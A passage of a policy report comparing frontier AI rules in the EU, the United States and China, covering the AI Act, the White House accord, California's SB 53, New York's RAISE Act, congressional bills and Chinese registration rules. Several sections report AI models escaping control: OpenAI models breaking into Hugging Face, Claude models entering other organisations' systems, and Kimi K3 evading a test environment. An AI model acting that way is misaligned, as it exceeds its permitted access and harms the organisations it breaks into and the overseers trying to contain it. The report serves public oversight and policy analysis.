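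Politics may also slow the Commission down. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that researchers and campaigners urged it to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" while the Trump administration was attacking the EU's digital rules. Nearly all the developers the Commission might fine are American, but it has acted against American companies under other laws. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for large digital platforms, and in January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok.

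### The Digital Omnibus

While the Commission prepared to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, by 16 months, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products by a year.

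The delay did not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare noted that they did not directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and those powers began on 2 August. The AI Office's remit now extends beyond models. It also enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices when a company offers an AI system built on its own model, or when a system forms part of a very large online platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI, for example, answers to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT. This should prevent disputes over which regulator is responsible, but it gives a small office more to do.

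The main argument for the delay was that companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how. The harmonised standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, and neither were many of the national regulators who would check those systems. In its proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission also cited consultations in which businesses described practical difficulties.

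The delay, however, means that people whom an automated system unfairly rejects for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Companies that prepared on time gained nothing from doing so, and those that didn't have reason to hope for another extension. Some of the postponed duties also don't depend on technical standards. For example, a bank can assign a competent employee to oversee its credit-scoring system without waiting for a standard.

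The rules for general-purpose models also lacked harmonised standards, but the EU used the code of practice as a stopgap and kept to the planned date. Writing a similar code for high-risk systems would have been much harder, because they range from exam software to medical devices and come from thousands of companies, while only a small number of companies make systemic-risk models. Some delay was probably justified, but the EU had an alternative to postponing everything.

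### France, Germany and the other member states

The AI Office alone supervises frontier models, so national governments have no direct part in it. They influenced the rules through the negotiations, and in November 2023 three of the largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, nearly prevented binding duties for these models. They proposed that developers of foundation models (then the usual term) should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany didn't want to burden their promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

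Spain, negotiating for the member states, reached a deal with the European Parliament that December. The Parliament got binding duties, and in exchange the three governments got a two-tier system, in which the heavier duties apply only to the largest models, and a code of practice that developers could use to show compliance. Mistral and Aleph Alpha have since signed the code.

France and Germany jointly called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules in November 2025, a day before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had gone further that June, calling for a pause because the rules were confusing.

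Member states also differ in how quickly they set up the authorities that enforce the rest of the Act. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. Denmark had its law in place on the day of the deadline. Spain had opened a dedicated agency in 2024, and Italy gave the task to two existing agencies in a September 2025 law.

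France and Germany, which had pressed hardest for more time, were slower. France presented a plan in September 2025 to divide the work among its existing regulators, with its consumer protection agency coordinating them. Germany's cabinet approved a bill only in February 2026. It would give the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, planned to open a national AI office by August 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

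These gaps limit the protection the AI Office can offer. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, but if a German hospital uses a product that another company built on the model, German regulators are mostly responsible for that product.

### How much of this came from international pledges?

Very little of the Act itself came from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not cover general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them because of the rapid spread of generative AI, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The European Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit. The final deal came five weeks after Bletchley, so the summit might have strengthened the Parliament's position against France, Germany and Italy. The Seoul commitments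 came too late to affect the text, because the member states gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed.

International pledges more plausibly influenced the code of practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when helping to draw up codes. The experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, while the Seoul signatories were publishing their frameworks. Much of the safety chapter follows the same sequence as the Seoul commitments, from identifying severe risks to holding back a model whose risks stay above the limits. But some companies already worked this way before Seoul, so the experts may have borrowed as much from company practice as from the summit.

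Mistral has apparently not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it agreed to give the AI Office one for any model with systemic risk. If it does not, it will have to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, or risk a fine.

Only eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the whole code, and a ninth, xAI, has signed only the safety chapter. The other eleven include Meta, Nvidia and all three Chinese companies. Article 55 still binds any of them that offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, but the Commission must then judge each company's own methods without a shared checklist.

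If a developer offers to make changes while the Commission is considering measures against it, Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to make that offer binding. If the developer then breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen a closed case. OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they are tightening their containment of models after the summer's incidents. The Commission could ask them to make those promises binding under Article 93, but it has not announced any such agreement.

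## The United States: a voluntary accord, state laws and federal bills

Most of the developers that the EU now supervises are based in the United States, which has no federal statute on frontier AI. The federal government relies on agreements with companies, including an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The binding rules come from the states, chiefly California, whose law took effect in January 2026, and New York, whose law is due to take effect in January 2027. Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further than either state's law, but none has passed.

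### From a reporting duty to confidential terms

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a general federal duty for frontier developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. It did not let officials block a model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Crowell & Moring (2023) summarises the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. These never had legal force, so Trump did not need to revoke them.

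The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, focused mostly on speeding up AI development but kept a role for government testing. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The center relied on developers to provide their models voluntarily.

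On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

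The government soon showed that it could already hold models back. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. OpenAI then had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use which version, because officials found it had similar capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency.

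The federal approach is therefore less voluntary than the administration suggests. If a company turns down a government review, officials may still intervene over its model. But export controls are an awkward tool for safety, because Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign rivals. They have little to do with a model that escapes from an American company's own test environment.

The White House tried to clear up the confusion on 4 August, when it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other developers. They agreed to a new voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which officials had spent two months preparing. According to Fortune (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. Smaller developers were unhappy about this.

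There is a case for keeping some of this secret, because a published list of tests could help a developer train its model to pass them, or show an attacker which abilities the government worries about. But that hardly justifies withholding the definition of a covered model, which California and the EU both publish. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes the process as one that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. If so, it may matter more than many public pledges, yet outsiders can't tell whether any company has kept to it.

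### The administration's case for voluntary rules

Trump has argued that AI companies already show "tremendous self-policing" and that outsiders would struggle to do the job for them because the models are "very complex", as he told reporters in September. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA will "nab" people who misuse models. Vice-President Vance made a similar case the same day, saying he preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

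The administration objects to foreign and global regulators partly over money and partly over values. At the 2025 Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign the statement, Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Action Plan said that too many international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, had promoted "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'" that did not reflect American values, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies.

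The complaint that codes such as the G7's are vague is fair, but vagueness is a reason to write more precise rules. The administration's own accord with the companies is no more precise. The argument from complexity is also weaker than it sounds, because the June order relies on government testers being able to learn something useful about a model in 30 days, even though frontier models are hard to evaluate and companies have most of the expertise. The FBI can arrest a person who misuses a model, but there is nobody to arrest when a model breaks into another company's systems without anyone's instructions.

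### What came before the Joint Commitment

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which changed what AI company employees were willing to say publicly. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

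They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development, writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. If a system's goals also differ from what its developers intended, each generation could pass the problem on to a more capable one.

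The request went to government because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. If several companies agree to slow down, someone has to check that each of them does. For example, a regulator would have to tell a data centre serving customers from one training a new model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one, with outside support when the time came.

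By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had gone further and proposed a slowdown. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated their proposals as new commitments with consequences for both the US and China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

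### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Trump had lunch with the executives at the White House on 29 September, and they came away with a two-page document, one page of which was signatures. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though the administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).)

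Six executives signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed at Seoul and made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

The companies agreed to put in place "four layers of controls and audits". The wording below draws on Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of the text.

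| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; ensure models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Which tests to run, and what result is too dangerous |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size, independence and power to delay a release |
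| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Who the auditor is, what access it gets, and whether anyone publishes its findings |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from all three groups and ensure that someone fixes any problems | What the directors do if the company's managers disagree |

This is close to how a bank organises risk management, with staff who run the controls, a separate team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Under this arrangement, a safety team that managers ignore can take its concerns to directors, and the auditor gives those directors a second opinion. The need for this was clear on the day of the signing, when, as Duball noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company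 had ignored them.

The weakness is in the words "operating as intended", because the auditor need not assess whether what the company intends is adequate. Suppose a company intends to test each model once, for an afternoon, for its ability to break out of a sealed computer network. If the auditor finds that staff ran every test for the full afternoon and recorded the results properly, the company passes, even if an afternoon is too short.

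The accord partly covers two of the five oversight duties, outside evaluation and testing. The companies don't promise to publish a safety framework, report incidents to anyone outside the company, or set a limit at which they would stop. At Seoul the same six had promised to hold back a model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough, so the accord is weaker on the most demanding duty. It also contains nothing about pacing, although some of its signatories had spent the summer asking for it. Amodei said after the meeting that the ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

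The clause on hacking is the accord's most specific promise and has the clearest origin. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents in testing. The promise is also the easiest to judge afterwards, because if a signatory's model broke into a hospital's records, for example, the company's controls would have failed regardless of what the auditor concluded.

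Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). He also said it was "almost like a constitution, in a way", but nobody announced any way to enforce it, as a constitution normally provides. Zuckerberg's description, "this is a start", was more modest and more accurate. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

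### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord contained no dates. On the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the force's leaders and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. SpaceX appears on the December list in place of xAI, which it acquired earlier that year.

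| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and review whether it is complying |

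*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates, which come from a White House statement. They make the accord much easier to check, because by the new year anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't name one will have missed the deadline. Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

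However, the deadlines apply mainly to setting things up. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also won't have much to examine at first, since the minimum standards aren't due until a month later. The last item is weaker than the others because a company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. Some signatories may also meet several deadlines without doing anything new. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI already have staff who monitor model safety.

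Each company chooses who checks its compliance: its own team, an auditor it pays and a committee of its own directors. Government officials helped set the deadlines, but the White House has not given them a right to inspect anything or announced that they will publish which companies complied. A company that misses a deadline faces no fine or other stated penalty. It might anger the president, which is a serious risk for a company with federal contracts or chips to export, but that risk depends on his priorities and his relations with the company. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

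In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Londono wrote the post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation.

Patrick Sullivan, who works for the audit firm A-LIGN, argued in the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors. Without them, he warned, auditors who do the work properly risk being undercut by those who don't. For example, one firm might offer to spend four months with a model and its engineers, while another offers to read the company's documents in two weeks for a tenth of the price. Both would count as external auditors under the accord, and the developer would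 choose between them. Sullivan has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but financial auditing had the same problem, and after the Enron scandal Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

### California's law

The states have done more to turn such promises into legal requirements. California's legislature first tried in 2024, when it passed a bill that would have required safety audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended that companies design their own safety practices but be required to disclose the evidence, and that government bodies have the means to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, sums up this approach in its title. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows the same approach.

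The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any major change within 30 days along with the reasons for it
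- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

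The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers, for example, a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

The most important provision requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. They can now owe up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI had ignored the pause that its framework called for in August 2026, California's attorney general could have sued. But a company can still avoid a violation by weakening its framework first, provided it publicly explains the change.

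The law is also weak on outside evaluation and on when developers must stop. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law sets no risk limit of its own. The $1 million penalty is also small for these companies. It would be 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. The law counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents qualify if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control so far, injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to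 report it only under the deception clause, and it may fall outside the duty altogether, because lawyers could argue about whether that clause applied.

Ziosi acknowledges this kind of gap and writes that California needs to ensure that companies report enough information on serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The study still considers the law a critical first step, because policymakers otherwise have to choose between acting too early on poor evidence and acting too late. One contributor to the study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

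Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, California was still deciding basic questions about how to apply it. The open questions Ziosi listed in November 2026 included which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so an injured company or a campaign group can't sue a developer for breaking it.

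In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, private plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against computer fraud, and cite SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. If the court accepts that argument, the fear of damages could change companies' behaviour more than a $1 million penalty would.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

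| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, after the amendments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
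| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The attorney general enforces the law in both states. New York's shorter deadline will probably become the practical standard for companies that operate in both, since a developer can send California much the same report it wrote for New York, twelve days early. New York's new office should also help, because it gives the state a permanent frontier AI staff inside a department experienced in supervising banks and insurers. Ziosi lists Illinois as a third state with a framework that SB 53 inspired.

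### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters later tried and failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, the Commerce Department also had to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The second argument is difficult because there is no federal statute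 on frontier AI.

The strongest argument for overriding state law is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and could let one state set policy for the whole country. This worry is reasonable for AI in general, since states are regulating chatbots and automated decisions in many different ways, as Duball noted, but it is much less convincing for frontier AI. Few states have acted, New York rewrote its bill to match California's, and the companies affected are among the richest in the world. If Congress overrode these laws without passing its own, safety frameworks and incident reporting in the United States would depend on voluntary promises.

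### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stricter state laws in place.

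| Proposal | Main sponsor and status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan; revised bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff; bill | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

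If a regulator can only block releases, a company can release its model unless officials find a problem in time. If the company needs approval first, it has to wait, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the release instead of missing the danger. Approval is therefore safer but causes more delay. It also depends heavily on the quality of the tests, because a regulator that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either approve or hold up every model.

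Trahan's bill has the opposite problem, because it would let a regulator block a model without giving it binding standards to apply. The regulator would have to justify each decision separately, and developers couldn't be sure beforehand what would count as dangerous. This would let the regulator adapt as models change, but it would also give companies many grounds for legal challenges.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to what the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for, since it would let the government require limits on the growth of capabilities. Evaluators based inside companies could see models during training, when the EU's powers are most open to dispute. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to outsiders, as happened at Hugging Face. The law on this is now so unsettled that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant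 and unpredictable legal claims". Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, so Trahan and Schiff should find it more receptive. But Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the outgoing House, said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive".

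A bill based on the accord is the most likely to avoid a veto. Trump has signed a document accepting that its measures might one day belong in law, and a bill requiring outside audits would only make the signatories do what they have promised. It would be far narrower than any of the three proposals, but it could specify who may act as an auditor and the consequences for a company that never hires one.

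## China: domestic controls and proposals for global governance

In practice, a company in China already needs government clearance before it opens an AI model to the public, a requirement that Senator Schiff's bill would introduce in the United States. The Chinese rules have applied since August 2023, and officials enforce them. But they deal mainly with the text and images a model produces, and much less with whether it could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, or could escape its developer's control. China addresses those dangers mostly through voluntary guidance.

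### The rules in force

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, wrote or co-wrote most of the binding rules. The legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law.

| Rule | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | File details of influential algorithms with the regulator |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | The same for tools that generate or alter media |
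| Interim Measures for generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Assess a service's security, register it and control its content |
| Measures on labelling | 1 September 2025 | Mark AI-made content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | A general article on AI; higher fines for security failures |

For a company in Hangzhou that wants to launch a chatbot, registration works roughly as follows.

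1. The company checks whether the Interim Measures apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China, and the duty to register falls on those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read this broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot. Research and internal use are exempt.
2. It assesses its own model, or pays another firm to do so, by sampling the training data and putting test questions to the model.
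3. It sends the results to the regulator's office in Zhejiang province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. Provincial officials review the file, try out the model and may ask for changes. They then pass the case to the national regulator in Beijing.
5. If the regulator accepts the model, it adds the service to a public list, and the company must display its registration number. A firm that builds an app on somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter procedure with the province.
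6. The company also files its algorithm, with a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch.
7. After launch, it must remove illegal content, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and tell the authorities. Inspectors can ask where its training data came from and how the algorithm works.

The Chinese term for registration, *bei'an*, means filing something for the record, and the Interim Measures never call it a licence. But in practice, companies wait for their registration number before they launch. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

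A technical document of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, set the test scores a model had to reach. It listed 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused everything.

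These rules have reached enforcement, the last of the five stages. In June 2025 the regulator reported on the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unregistered services. Officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Neither California nor the EU has announced a penalty under its rules for frontier models.

The labelling measures require both a noticeable mark, such as a caption on a video, and hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden data and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. These measures help against deepfakes but have little to do with the five oversight duties.

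The Cybersecurity Law is the only national statute in the table, and its new article on AI is the vaguest provision there. The article commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no duties on developers. It may still matter later, because regulators who want stricter rules can now cite a statute that calls for supervision.

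### How far they reach severe risks

| Duty | Binding rules | Guidance and voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | None; the assessment goes to the regulator | Companies' pledges of December 2024 mention risk baselines |
| Testing before release | Required, mainly for content | Official framework covers misuse and loss of control |
| Outside evaluation | Officials try out the model before registration | Third-party assessments and audits of open models |
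| Reporting serious incidents | Cybersecurity incidents and illegal content | Proposals to share warnings between countries |
| Stopping at agreed risk limits | Regulator can refuse or suspend a service; no limit on capabilities | Developers should be able to block a misbehaving agent |

China enforces testing before release more thoroughly than any other duty, but the test is designed for less severe harms. Its pass mark allows one bad answer in ten, which may be tolerable when the failures are insults or bad medical advice. That standard would be far too lax for instructions on making a nerve agent, where a single correct answer is enough to do harm. None of the 31 risks names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a catch-all for other illegal content could cover a request for a weapon recipe. A version from October 2023 urged developers to watch for models that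 deceive people or copy themselves, and for uses such as writing malware and making biological weapons, but it included no test for them.

Chinese law punishes both hackers and those who supply their tools. Since November 2025, most network operators have also had to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than those in New York's law or the EU's code. But operators only have to report incidents that damage networks or data, so a developer that finds its new model can break into a bank doesn't have to report it under these rules.

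The research exemption matters most for loss of control. If a Chinese model broke out of a laboratory test, as OpenAI's did in July, the registration rules would not apply, though its developer might have to report a cybersecurity incident.

The rules probably leave another gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Interim Measures regulate services, and a company that only posts a file for developers abroad isn't clearly offering one to the Chinese public. Whoever downloads the file can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which undoes the behaviour that the regulator tested. China's leading developers release much of their best work as open-weight models. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, cited more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models as a success, according to TMTPost,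 a Chinese technology news site.

### The guidance on loss of control

Chinese official guidance is much more explicit about extreme risks than the binding rules. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the wording through two editions of the national AI Safety Governance Framework. The first edition, of September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The second, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

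The framework sets no capability threshold and no penalties. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents that came slightly closer to operational rules. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. As The Straits Times notes, Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent bodies auditing open models. China has not proposed putting monitors inside companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

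Some Chinese institutes test for severe risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models against "yellow lines" (warnings) and "red lines" (unacceptable danger). No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. The registration process does not include such tests, and the laboratory cannot block the release of a model that does badly.

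Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is mainly a network of universities and research bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also runs model evaluations. Tanner and colleagues report that the academy launched an initiative in Geneva in July 2026, asking organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks.

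In one of the more worrying results about a Chinese model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

China might be able to close part of the gap without a new law. The registration standard is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because officials judge applications by it. If the regulator added tests for biological or cyber misuse to the standard, every company seeking a registration number would have to run them. The tests would still not cover models that never become a public service in China.

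### How far a general AI law has got

The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft AI law to the legislature, but no draft arrived. The best evidence of the law's current status is the *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the annual legislative plan of the NPC Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws between full sessions of the National People's Congress (NPC). The plan, last amended in April, lists 15 bills for continued reading and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. It includes "the healthy development of AI" among its preparatory projects, as one of several topics on which officials should press ahead with research and drafting. The committee will schedule a reading if circumstances allow.

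Chinese officials have talked all year about speeding up AI legislation. The State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, and in July the planning agency promised to speed up an AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, said China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" legislation on AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Wang said China would also establish safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

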